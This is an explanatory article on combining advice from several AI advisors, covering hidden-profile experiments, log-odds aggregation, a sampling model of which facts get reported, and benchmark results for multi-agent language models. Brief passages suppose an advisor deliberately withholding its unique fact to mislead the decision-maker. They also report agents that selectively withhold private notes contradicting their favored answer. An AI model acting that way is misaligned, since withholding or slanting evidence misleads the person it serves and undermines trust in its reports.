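# How one person should combine advice from several specialized AI advisors

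## The problem of one decision-maker with several AI advisors

A person facing a decision can consult several AI systems, each of which has read a different part of the relevant material. In a hospital, for example, one system may read the scans and another the patient's history. The person then has to turn their answers into one choice. How good that choice is depends on which facts the systems pass on and how much weight the person gives each answer. Psychologists have run experiments on these questions since the 1980s, at first with human advisors, and computer scientists have since adapted some of the experiments to language models.

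The *decision-maker* is the one person who receives the advice and makes the choice. An *advisor* is an AI system that has seen some of the relevant material and reports to the decision-maker. The *panel* is all the advisors that the decision-maker consults on one decision.

### An outage with two possible causes

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that must find out why a complex system has failed. One agent watches the network logs, one the hardware sensors and one the software exceptions (the error reports that programs produce when something goes wrong). Suppose these agents report to a human operations manager at a payments company instead of settling the matter among themselves, and a fourth agent, which reads customer complaints, reports to her too. Payments have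 been failing since the early morning. The manager has time either to roll back last night's software release or to take a suspect storage unit out of service, but not both.

All four systems start from the same incident ticket, which records that the failures were noticed soon after the release, that the release changed the payment code, and that an earlier release of the same code caused an outage in the spring. Each of these facts points to the software. But each system has also found something that the other three have not. The network logs show delays on the link to the storage unit before the release went out. The sensors show the unit running hot. The exceptions come from programs that timed out waiting for data, and none come from the new code. Some of the complaints are from customers whose payments still run on the old version. Each of these findings points to the storage unit.

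The three facts on the ticket are *shared information*, which every advisor has before anyone reports. Each of the other four is *unique information*, which only one advisor has (much of the psychology literature calls it "unshared"). Real material also contains facts that two or three out of four advisors have seen. Experimenters usually leave these out because the two extremes are easier to control.

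### The hidden profile

The manager faces a *hidden profile*, a decision in which the shared information favors a wrong option and only the pooled unique information reveals the right one. The idea goes back to an experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), though Stasser and Titus called the arrangement a "severely biased" distribution of information.

In one experiment, students met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate was described by sixteen items of information. The strongest candidate had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative, while each of the two rivals had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. In 18 groups every member read everything, and 83% of those groups chose the strongest candidate. In another 38 groups the experimenters split the items among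 the members. Each member read all four of the strongest candidate's negative items but only two of the eight positive ones, a different two for each member. Each member also read all of a rival's positive items. Together the four members still had all the information, and the experimenters had told them that their descriptions might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose the strongest candidate. Discussion did not help much. When the split favored the same rival for every member, 25% of members preferred the strongest candidate before the discussion and 20% after it.

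The groups that read everything are the standard of comparison. They represent the *full-information condition*, in which one person or model (or every member of a group) receives all the facts at once. This standard is 83% rather than 100% because people who have read the whole file still disagree about candidates. A fair test of a group or a panel therefore measures how far it falls short of what full information would have achieved. Li and colleagues make the same comparison for language models and also find a wide gap. Groups of agents with the facts scattered among them reached 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%.

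Stasser and Titus cautioned that "best" meant the option that most of the available information supports, which need not be the option that turns out well. The same holds for the manager, since all seven facts together may favor the storage unit even if the release is the cause.

Each scattered item in the election experiment slightly favored one candidate, and a member who heard it could tell which one. In some hidden profiles, an item's relevance is harder to see. In one task that Li and colleagues tested, a village must evacuate to one of three places. One participant alone learns that the river's level is just below the bridge on the way to the first place, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third learns that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel on the way to the second place, and a fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. It takes both facts about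 a route to rule it out, so the group must combine all four to see that the third place is the answer. But the participant who knows where the truck was heading has no particular reason to mention it. A careful advisor can likewise leave out a decisive fact, because only another advisor has the information that makes it decisive.

### One judge, several advisors

Unlike the students in 1985, who had to reach agreement as a group, the operations manager does not need anybody's agreement. Psychologists study positions like hers in an experimental setting called a *judge-advisor system*, in which one person decides after hearing advisors who have no vote. They usually cite *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) as the source for this setting. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and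 colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies of advice. In the typical experiment it describes, a participant answers a set of quantitative questions, sees the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and gives a revised answer. The experimenter then compares the revision with a benchmark, such as the answer that equal weighting would have produced.

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on AI advisors, extends this setting to machines. It covers only systems that advise and leave the decision to a human, as the manager's panel does, and excludes those that act on their own or act unless someone overrides them.

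Neither line of research fits the manager's case exactly. Hidden-profile experiments keep strict track of who holds which fact, but the people or agents in them talk to one another and usually have to agree on an answer. In judge-advisor experiments, one person decides and others advise, as in her case, but the advice is mostly an opinion or a number, with no record of the facts behind it. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) reviews more than 25 years of hidden-profile work and argues that its lessons hold for group decisions in general. Extending those lessons to a single judge seems reasonable for findings about which facts come out, since an advisor that reports to one person must also select what to report. It is less safe for findings that depend on the pressure to agree. Unlike a group member, the manager can also decide what each advisor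 has to answer before it hears from the others.

### Log-odds, and a worked example

Putting numbers on the facts helps show how a panel goes wrong, and log-odds are a convenient scale for this. Odds are the ratio of two probabilities, so if option A has an 80% chance of being right and option B has a 20% chance, the odds for A are 4 to 1. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of that ratio. Zero means the two options are equally likely, a positive number means A is more likely, and a negative number means B is more likely.

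What makes the scale useful is that evidence adds up on it. The weight of a fact is the logarithm of how many times likelier the fact would be if A were right than if B were right:

weight of a fact = log [ P(fact, if A is right) / P(fact, if B is right) ]

In the 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good states that the final log-odds equal the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence. He compares positive and negative weights to those in opposite pans of the scales of justice. The weights of several facts can be added when the facts are independent given the truth, meaning that someone who already knew which option was right would not learn anything about the others from one of the facts. Two temperature readings from the same faulty sensor would fail this test.

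A sum of log-odds can keep growing while the probability barely changes. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, gives the example of someone who starts at even odds and learns five independent facts, each of which doubles the odds. The probability rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. These increases shrink even though each fact is equally strong and adds the same amount to the log-odds.

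In a simplified version of the manager's problem, option A is to roll back the release and option B is to take out the storage unit. Before any evidence, the two are equally likely to be right, so the log-odds start at 0. The facts are independent given which option is right. Each of the three shared facts adds 1 to the log-odds for A, and each of the four advisors also holds one unique fact that subtracts 1. With natural logarithms, one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which moves a person from 50% to 73%. Good put the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive at odds of about 5 to 4. One unit is a little over four times that weight, so its effect is modest but noticeable.

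Each advisor holds the three shared facts and one of the unique facts, so each arrives at 3 − 1 = +2, which is a probability of 88% for A. The manager can combine the four answers with an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several answers into one. The table compares three such rules with a single advisor's answer and with the full-information condition.

| What the manager relies on | Calculation | Log-odds for A | Probability of A | Choice |
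|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advisor | 3 − 1 | +2 | 88% | A |
| A vote | 4 to 0 | none | none | A |
| The average of the advisors | (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 | +2 | 88% | A |
| The sum of the advisors | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 | +8 | 99.97% | A |
| All seven facts, each counted once | 3 − 4 | −1 | 27% | B |

The advisors all agree, but their combined evidence shows that they are wrong, because it gives B a 73% chance of being the right choice. Yet each advisor weighed its four facts correctly, and 88% is the right probability for anyone who has only those four facts. The advisors also didn't conceal anything, since nobody asked them for more than a judgment.

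Missing even one of the four unique facts also changes the result. If the manager hears only three, the total is 3 − 3 = 0, which favors neither option. If she hears only two, the total is back to +1 and she chooses A.

This example is constructed, and it is not a reason to distrust every unanimous panel, because the situation it describes would be rare. Suppose that each fact could as easily have pointed the other way, with the same strength. Then, among panels whose three shared facts all favor A, the four unique facts would all oppose A in about 2 cases in 100. No other combination of unique facts would reverse the choice. In the remaining 98 cases, A is the better bet and the panel recommends it, but the manager would have made the same choice from the incident ticket alone. Consulting four specialized advisors could have changed her choice only in the 2 rare cases. Stasser and Titus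 likewise argue that group discussion is critical when the scattered facts would overturn the first impression, because otherwise the members could simply act on the preferences they came with.

### What an advisor can send

The four advisors in the example sent the manager their conclusions, but they could have sent something else. Kämmer and colleagues report that advice in laboratory studies has taken the form of recommendations, numerical estimates, additional information and guidance on how to decide. When panel members have read different material, a manager can usefully separate four kinds of message: a recommendation, a probability, the facts, and the facts with their sources.

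A recommendation conveys the least information, and in the example it conveys none about the unique facts. An advisor whose unique fact favors B stands at +2 and recommends A. If that fact had favored A, the advisor would have stood at +4 and still recommended A. The three shared facts outweigh the one unique fact, so the vote would have been 4 to 0 for A whichever option the unique facts favored.

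A probability is better, because +4 is 98% and +2 is 88%, and the difference reflects the unique fact. But the manager can interpret that difference only if she knows how much of each figure comes from the shared ticket, and the more careful rules for combining the advisors' answers rely on that knowledge. Without it, she can't tell which of two very different situations produced four reports of 88%. If the advisors had worked from entirely separate evidence, the correct total would be +8 and A would be almost certain. If they hold the facts in the example, B is the better choice.

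Suppose instead that each advisor reports its facts. The manager then receives sixteen statements, twelve for A and four for B. If she recognizes that the twelve are three facts reported four times each, she gets −1 and chooses B. If the wording varies too much for her to notice, she gets +8 again. For example, one system may report that "failures followed the deployment" and another that "error rates rose overnight after the update", and a tired reader could well count these as two findings. If sources are attached, the reader can see that both statements come from the same ticket. Sources also reveal partial dependence, as when two different findings come from one sensor.

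The better messages take more effort to read, and a manager relies on advisors to avoid having to read everything. Still, some evidence suggests that people want more than a recommendation. *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) observed that researchers had mostly treated advice as a recommendation of one option. It compared people's reactions to several types of advice in two studies and found that decision-makers often preferred information about the alternatives. This finding is about preferences and doesn't show whether people use the information well.

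### Two failures

The average and the sum both lead the manager to A, but for different reasons. The average gives the shared facts their full weight but each unique fact only a quarter of its weight, because only one of the four advisors holds it, so the result is 3 − 4/4 = +2. This is the milder form of *missed unique information*, in which the fact reaches the decision-maker only as part of an advisor's number, and averaging dilutes it. In the complete form, the one advisor that holds the fact doesn't report it, so the decision-maker never receives it.

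The sum counts each unique fact once but each shared fact four times, giving 12 − 4 = +8. This is *over-weighted shared material*. It comes from *correlation neglect*, treating sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence or make the same errors. The advisors in this example share only evidence, but advisors can also share errors. Four systems that run on the same language model may all misread the same line in a log. They may also share a *framing*, the way a question is posed, including which options and considerations count as relevant. If the question in the ticket is whether to roll back the release, all four may answer it without ever considering the storage unit.

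These failures undercut the usual reasons for consulting several advisors. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AI systems, gives two: the random errors of different advisors tend to cancel, and different advisors bring different information. It adds that the benefit is greatest when the advice is independent. Errors that all the advisors make do not cancel, and different information does not help a decision-maker who never receives it. She can try to prevent these problems through the aggregation rule and the *elicitation protocol*, a fixed procedure for what she asks the advisors, in what order, and what they see of each other's answers.

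All of this assumes that the advisors are honest, meaning that none is trying to mislead the decision-maker. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that research on advice typically makes a similar assumption, treating advisors as passive and non-strategic. The paper itself studies an advisor that shapes its recommendation around how it expects the client to combine it with the output of a personal AI. An advisor with its own aim could deliberately hold back its unique fact. The manager would see the same 4-to-0 vote, and asking for facts and sources would help only as far as she could check them.

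## Why widely known facts are reported more often than unique ones

An honest advisor still has to choose what to report, since it may have read thousands of log entries and the manager wants a few lines. Even if every advisor picked its facts at random, she would hear a fact on the incident ticket more often than a finding that only one advisor holds, because any of the four advisors could mention the ticket fact. Stasser and Titus proposed this "biased sampling model" of discussion along with their election experiment, and later researchers turned it into a formula.

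### The sampling formula

Suppose that each advisor holding a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the other advisors. One holder leaves it out with probability 1 − p, and all n holders leave it out with probability (1 − p)^n. The fact reaches the decision-maker unless that happens:

P(the fact surfaces) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a unique fact n is 1, and the formula gives p.

If each advisor in the outage example reports two of its four facts at random, p is one half. A ticket fact then has a 94% chance of being reported (1 − (1/2)^4), a fact held by two advisors has a 75% chance, and a unique fact has a 50% chance. The manager needs all four unique facts to choose the storage unit (option B), and the chance that all four are reported is only 6%.

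With each ticket fact worth +1 for rolling back the release (option A) and each unique fact worth −1, the expected evidence in the reports is

3 × 0.9375 − 4 × 0.5 = +0.81

which still favors A, although all seven facts together come to −1. This assumes that the manager recognizes repeated facts and counts each one once. She receives eight statements, and on average six of them come from the ticket. If she counted every statement separately, the average would be +4.

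The outcomes are poor individually as well as on average. Across all the combinations of facts the four advisors could send, the manager chooses A 63% of the time, finds the evidence evenly balanced 23% of the time and chooses B 14% of the time.

### Shorter reports and larger panels

The table shows how these figures change with the length of the reports.

| Facts each advisor reports | A shared fact surfaces | A unique fact surfaces | All four unique facts surface | Expected log-odds for A | The manager chooses B |
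|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 68% | 25% | 0.4% | +1.05 | 12% |
| 2 of 4 | 94% | 50% | 6% | +0.81 | 14% |
| 3 of 4 | 99.6% | 75% | 32% | −0.01 | 32% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | −1 | 100% |

Even when each advisor omits only one fact, the manager chooses B less than a third of the time. In another 42% of cases, the evidence favors neither option.

Real reports usually include a much smaller share of the material behind them. If an advisor picks five findings out of 200, each has a 2.5% chance of being mentioned. A finding that four advisors have is then reported 9.6% of the time, nearly four times as often as one that only a single advisor has. As each advisor's chance of mentioning a finding falls, this ratio approaches the number of advisors who have it. Most of the shared findings also go unreported in such a panel, so the manager may see little repetition and have no hint that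 anything is missing.

Adding advisors can make the problem worse or better, depending on what they have read. Suppose the manager doubles the panel to eight, each advisor still mentions any given fact it knows half the time, and the four new systems have read only the ticket. Each ticket fact then surfaces 99.6% of the time, while each unique fact still surfaces 50% of the time, so the expected evidence for A rises from +0.81 to +0.99. If each new system also knows a different unique fact against A, the expected evidence becomes −1.01, and the reports on average point to B. That is still weaker than the full evidence, since all eleven facts total −5, which makes B 99% likely, while −1.01 corresponds to 73%.

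*Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions* (Cruz, 1994) developed an alternative to the account by Stasser and Titus. Like the sampling formula, this model included group size in its predictions. It predicted that smaller groups that started with a lower percentage of shared information would exchange more information and decide more accurately.

### What the formula assumes

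In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes apply the same formula to groups of four people who discuss candidates from memory, so p is the probability that a person recalls a fact. They say the formula holds only if every fact is equally easy to recall, every member recalls equally well, and recalling one fact is independent of recalling another. Members must also remember a fact either correctly or not at all, and mention everything they remember. The group then chooses the option that looks best on the facts mentioned.

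AI advisors that summarize documents don't forget them as people do, so for them p mostly describes which facts they select. Independence may hold better for advisors that report separately than for people in a room, where one person's remark can remind another of something or make repeating a point unnecessary. It may also fail for a new reason, because advisors built on the same model could select the same facts. If all four always picked the same ticket facts, each ticket fact would be reported only half the time, no more often than a unique one, but whenever it was reported, all four advisors would report it.

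The formula's least realistic assumption is that advisors treat every fact equally. An advisor that selects facts to support its recommendation of A would drop its unique fact first, while one that tries to add to the ticket would report it first. The formula is most useful as a baseline, because it gives the imbalance that would arise if no advisor favored any fact. Any preference for supporting evidence would add to this imbalance.

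### What human groups discuss

*Information sharing in decision-making groups* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys, 1994) found this imbalance in three-person group discussions. Each group chose one of three hypothetical candidates to teach an introductory psychology course. The researchers gave all the members some of the information about each candidate and divided the rest among them at random. The groups discussed much more of their shared information than of their unique information.

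Many experiments have used some version of this design. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups. In the 23 studies that allowed the comparison, they found a correlation of 0.69, after correcting for measurement error, between whether information was shared or unique and how long groups discussed it. Equal time would have given a correlation near zero. The result indicates a large and fairly consistent difference in favor of shared information, although it doesn't show how many minutes groups spent on each kind. The size of the difference varied a good deal, with most of the underlying correlations estimated to lie between 0.39 and 0.98.

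The kind of task accounted for some of this variation. An *intellective* task has a correct answer that follows from the available information and generally accepted criteria, while a *judgmental* task requires the group to reach a consensus without such a standard. The correlation was 0.62 for intellective tasks and 0.86 for judgmental ones, though only four studies used judgmental tasks. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992) had tested a similar idea with a murder mystery, telling some groups that they had enough evidence to solve it and others that they did not. A manager who believes an outage has a findable cause is closer to the intellective case than a committee choosing among candidates.

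Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that team performance correlated more strongly with discussion of unique information (0.50) than with general openness (0.32), meaning how broadly a team communicated regardless of who knew what beforehand. Teams shared more information when their discussions were structured, when members cooperated, when members were similar, and when more of them could have found the answer alone. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch point out that the last two conditions describe the teams with the least to gain from sharing. They also caution that much of the evidence on cooperation is correlational, so sharing may instead make teams cooperative.

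A later meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) covered 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. According to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. Larger groups had longer discussions with a greater proportion of shared information, but did not necessarily discuss more unique information or make better decisions, according to the same summary. The sampling formula predicts roughly this pattern. The finding remains a standard starting point for work on machines. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) uses it to motivate experiments with artificial agents, but cautions that these agents may not share the human bias.

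Another meta-analysis combined 45 independent effects from 20 publications on the sampling advantage of shared facts. Groups again discussed more shared than unique information, but the advantage was smaller than the researchers had expected. It was smaller still when groups had few options and when they had less than 30 minutes. The effect of time is puzzling, because a longer discussion gives every fact more chances to come up and should narrow the relative gap between shared and unique facts. Perhaps groups spend the extra time repeating what they have already mentioned. Groups with a hidden profile also tended to show a smaller bias than groups whose options were equally attractive, so a strong bias toward shared facts may not be the main reason groups so often fail at hidden profiles.

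### Biased pooling or too little pooling

In the sampling formula, a low p leaves many unique facts unreported and skews the reported facts toward shared ones. Researchers disagree about which effect does more to prevent groups from solving hidden profiles.

*Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) compared real groups with two benchmarks. The first estimated how well groups would do without discussion by averaging the quality of the members' individual decisions beforehand. The second came from groups in a modified procedure, where only the members' own limitations, not their interaction, could prevent a solution. Real groups did better than the first benchmark but worse than the second. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt attributed the shortfall to the amount of information pooled rather than to a bias toward shared information, though they described their data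 as preliminary. A year later, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch's review of hidden-profile research treated the intensity and the bias of discussion separately and recommended improving both.

The meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues gives their argument some support. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations with decision quality from that meta-analysis. *Information coverage*, the extent to which members pooled their unique information, had a correlation of 0.56. *Discussion focus*, the extent to which they concentrated on unique information, had a correlation of only 0.25.

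In the outage example, one of these measures changes while the other stays the same. When each advisor reports two of its four facts at random, the advisors report half of the unique facts on average, and a quarter of their statements concern unique facts. When each advisor reports all four, they report every unique fact, but unique facts still make up a quarter of the statements. The manager usually chooses A in the first case and always chooses B in the second, even though the discussion focus is the same in both.

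The bias is still harmful. Suppose each of the seven facts had a 50% chance of being reported, however many advisors held it. The manager would then choose B half the time instead of 14% of the time, even though she heard no more unique facts. The improvement would come entirely from hearing fewer ticket facts, which would be a strange goal and would do harm whenever the ticket supported the right answer. Getting advisors to report more unique facts doesn't have this drawback.

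Correlations across groups also can't establish that better coverage causes better decisions, because groups that pool more information may be more capable in other ways. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which each member of a three-person group had to argue for a different candidate. This brought out more unique information but didn't improve the decisions. This may be partly because people discount facts that contradict a preference they already have. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which only 25% of individuals who formed a preference and then read every fact chose correctly.

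Recent evidence suggests that a group can repeat shared information less without revealing more private facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) measured both in human groups helped by a language model. When the model worked with individual members, groups spent less of their discussion restating information that everyone had, but members didn't reveal significantly more private facts. When it worked with the group as a whole, members revealed more private facts than those in groups without a facilitator. A manager whose AI advisors give less repetitive reports therefore can't assume that the reports contain more of their unique findings.

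### Groups with a common financial goal

People in a group may also choose badly because they want different things. One version of the 1985 experiment was meant to make every member favor the same weaker candidate, but up to a third preferred someone else. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes suspected that members disagreed about what made a good candidate, so they repeated the experiment with positive, neutral or negative ratings in place of descriptions. Every member of a group earned a dollar for each positive rating of the candidate the group chose and lost 50 cents for each negative one, so nobody could gain by concealing anything.

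Twenty-four students met in changing groups of four. In the first three rounds they relied on memory, and only 2 of 18 groups chose the best candidate, fewer than expected from random guessing. In the last two rounds they kept their notes during the discussion, and all 12 groups chose correctly. Practice may have helped a little in the later rounds, but the difference is very large.

The sampling formula shows why memory mattered so much. In one round, the best candidate had eight positive ratings, all unique, and four negative ratings that everyone had seen. The main rival had four positive ratings that everyone had seen and four unique negative ones. Let s be the probability that at least one of the four members recalls a shared rating, so that s = 1 − (1 − p)^4. On average, the best candidate looks better to the group when

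8p − 2s > 4s − 2p

and this holds only if p is above 0.58. The students recalled about 33% of what they had read. At that rate, the recalled ratings would make the best candidate appear to be worth about $1.05 and the rival about $2.54, when their true values were $6 and $2. Groups could therefore mention everything they remembered, weigh it correctly and still choose the rival.

Lightle and colleagues then cut the number of ratings per candidate from 16 to 7. Students now recalled 85% of the ratings correctly, and at that rate the formula predicts that groups will find the best candidate 78% of the time. Groups found it 35% of the time, compared with the 5% of individuals who had preferred it before the discussion. Reluctance to speak doesn't seem to explain why groups fell short of the prediction. Groups had checklists for recording what members remembered, and they filled in 60% of them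 completely. 93% of groups chose a candidate that scored highest, or tied for highest, on their own list.

In their lists, students got nearly 13% of the ratings wrong, for example writing "positive" where the sheet had "negative". Other members could correct a mistake about a shared rating, and did so in 124 of 141 cases, but nobody could correct a mistake about a unique one. In a hidden profile, this helps the wrong option, because the group corrects errors in the evidence for it but not in the evidence against it. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had corrected unique ratings as often as shared ones. Differences in members' memory and a tendency to forget bad news about a favorite explained much less.

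Lightle and colleagues add that groups may spend so long on shared information partly because they need to sort out conflicting memories. Some of the time that looks wasted would then be spent checking. Critics had objected that bare ratings might be unusually easy to misremember. Lightle and colleagues reply that ordinary descriptions probably produce more errors, but their estimate for the 1985 experiment rests on an assumption they call extreme.

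The same kind of error can affect the manager's panel even if every advisor reports everything it knows. Suppose the system that monitors the sensors misreads the storage unit's temperature as normal, and she counts this as a point for A. The total changes from −1 to +1, so she chooses to roll back the release. If each advisor had the students' 13% chance of getting its unique fact backwards, at least one of the four would do so about 42% of the time. Misreading a ticket fact would be less dangerous if the other three advisors read it correctly and the manager noticed the disagreement.

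## Whether AI advisors report what only they know

In the experiment by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, students usually missed the best candidate when they relied on memory but always found it when they kept their notes. An AI agent is like a student with notes, because its documents stay in its input throughout a discussion. Yet in most experiments, groups of AI agents have not solved hidden profiles easily, which suggests that forgetting is not their main obstacle.

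### How HiddenBench is built

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. They designed three tasks by hand, adapted five from experiments with people, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate 200 candidates for the rest. Each candidate had a scenario, at least three options, some facts shared by all agents, and one fact unique to each agent.

Li and colleagues then ran each candidate task ten times in each condition with GPT-4.1 agents that had not yet talked to one another. They kept a task only if at least 80% of answers were correct when the agents had all the facts, which showed that the task was solvable, and at most 20% were correct when the facts were split, which showed that an agent could rarely succeed alone. Only 57 of the 200 candidates passed.

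The evacuation task from the first section is one of the three hand-designed tasks. Four village leaders choose among West City, East Town and North Hill, and all four know the same seven facts. West City has hotels with supplies, and East Town offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a school that lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But the unique facts rule out the routes to West City and East Town, while the driveway to North Hill remains open.

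The agents exchange messages over several rounds, and then each gives a final answer. Li and colleagues asked the agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and didn't tell them that their information differed.

The benchmark's thresholds partly account for the low score before discussion and the high score with all the facts, but they don't determine how much of that gap discussion closes. The scores also don't estimate how often a panel goes wrong in ordinary decisions, because the shared information is misleading in every task.

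### Results for fifteen models

Li and colleagues tested 15 models and measured the share of agents that chose the correct option. Before discussion, that share ranged from 8% to 22% across models. The averages in the first section, 30.1% after discussion and 80.7% with full information, come from these tests.

The models differed widely. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% when given all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than when given all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group of its copies would do. A manager therefore can't infer from an advisor's test scores that it will pass on the information it has.

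People had the same difficulty, though less severely. Li and colleagues had 96 participants do three of the tasks in groups of four, with 15 minutes to chat. Participants earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if their whole group was right. When the facts were split among the group, 12.5% chose correctly before the discussion and 38.5% afterward, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3% on the same tasks, and reached 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 chose correctly more often than people when given all the facts.

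Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 agents scored 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Even the best score was 50 points below the full-information level. Li and colleagues suggest that extended discussion reinforces a wrong consensus, but the scores are uncertain by 3 to 10 points, so the decline after fifteen rounds could be partly chance.

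Larger groups generally gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 0.348 with three agents, 0.250 with four, 0.064 with five, 0.197 with six and 0.006 with seven. The decline is uneven, and Li and colleagues used only five tasks for each of the three largest sizes. Some decline would occur even if agents in larger groups were just as likely to share their facts, because each agent in the generated tasks has one unique fact and the instructions for generating the tasks required every such fact to be necessary. If each agent reports its fact with probability 0.7, the chance that all the facts come out is 34% with three agents and 8% with seven.

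### Newer models

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran HiddenBench on 15 models, some of them newer, to get a baseline for a controller that steers discussions. When the agents simply took turns, the group's final choice was right in 28.5% of tasks on average, up from 8.3% without discussion. When the agents had all the facts, the average was 73.1%.

In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its reasoning mode switched off. Its groups chose correctly 24.6% of the time.

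| Model | Tested by | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Li and colleagues | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Babu and colleagues | 29.2% | 86.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Babu and colleagues | 46.7% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Babu and colleagues | 38.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Babu and colleagues | 43.1% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Imel and colleagues | 24.6% | 89.7% |

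The rows are not strictly comparable because Li and colleagues score individual agents, the other two teams score the group's choice, and the discussions differed in format. So the lower figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is not evidence that newer versions are worse. Still, each model in the table did much better with all the facts than after a discussion. None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

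Imel and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussions for the unique facts and found only 1.7% of them stated in full. The search matched exact wording, so it missed paraphrases, and the true rate of disclosure must be higher. In a second test, which avoids this problem, they gave the transcript of each discussion to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to decide. On these tasks, it was right less often with the transcript (25.6%) than with only the task description and the options (35.9%, roughly what guessing would give).

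However, discussion can sometimes work better than giving one model all the facts. Babu and colleagues generated a second set of tasks, in which a group of travelers must find the trip that best fits their combined preferences. Across 12 models, discussion led to the right trip 49.8% of the time, while models that received every preference at once found it 36.6% of the time. Babu and colleagues suggest that a model can overlook facts in a long input, and that discussion may bring them out.

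### Why the facts stay unspoken

Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them. On 18 of the tasks, they made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had shared them.

They attribute the problem to each agent not considering that the others may lack information it has, or may have information they haven't mentioned. In the better discussions, agents showed some awareness of this. One Gemini-2.5-Pro agent replied that a point about the dam was new to it. Agents in the weaker groups agreed on East Town before sharing the facts that only one of them knew.

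Unawareness does not seem to be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents what they had been unaware of, accuracy reached only 36.7%. Asking the agents to share all their information raised it to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% with full information.

Another cause is that agents select facts that fit the answer they already favor. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on a choice between two job candidates. Each agent had private notes, labeled as known only to it, and could reveal at most one per round. Models that reason before answering tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice and withhold contrary ones. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, more often revealed enough evidence to settle the question but used it less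 well.

The sampling formula leaves out this preference for supporting evidence. In a hidden profile, the shared facts have already led most agents to the wrong option, so the preference makes them hold back the notes that the group needs.

The limit of one or two sentences could also partly explain why agents didn't report what only they knew. Imel and colleagues added a request for a full, careful reply and found no detectable improvement in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But they kept the instruction to be concise, so the agents had conflicting instructions and the effect of brevity remains unclear.

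### Advisors who confer before reporting

The manager's four systems could confer about the outage and then send her one view, report to her separately, or report to a coordinating AI that writes her a summary. Nearly all the results so far come from agents that confer, so they apply most directly to the first arrangement.

When agents confer, they can lose facts that they would have reported on their own. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gave agents partial evidence and an initial stance, then measured how many facts remained after each round. Before the debate, the agents expressed nearly all their evidence. On news topics, GPT-4.1 agents then lost 67.8% of the critical facts during full discussion, but only 19.2% over three rounds without interaction.

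Mansuri and colleagues offer a model of when a discussion can recover from a wrong majority. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees gives the majority's answer anyway with probability c. Having done so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it voices its disagreement instead, others may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering moves agents toward the correct answer. When almost everyone is wrong, the correct minority grows only if

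(1 − c)γ > ca

The left side is the rate at which open disagreement corrects agents, and the right side is the rate at which the majority absorbs them. Solving for c gives a threshold:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

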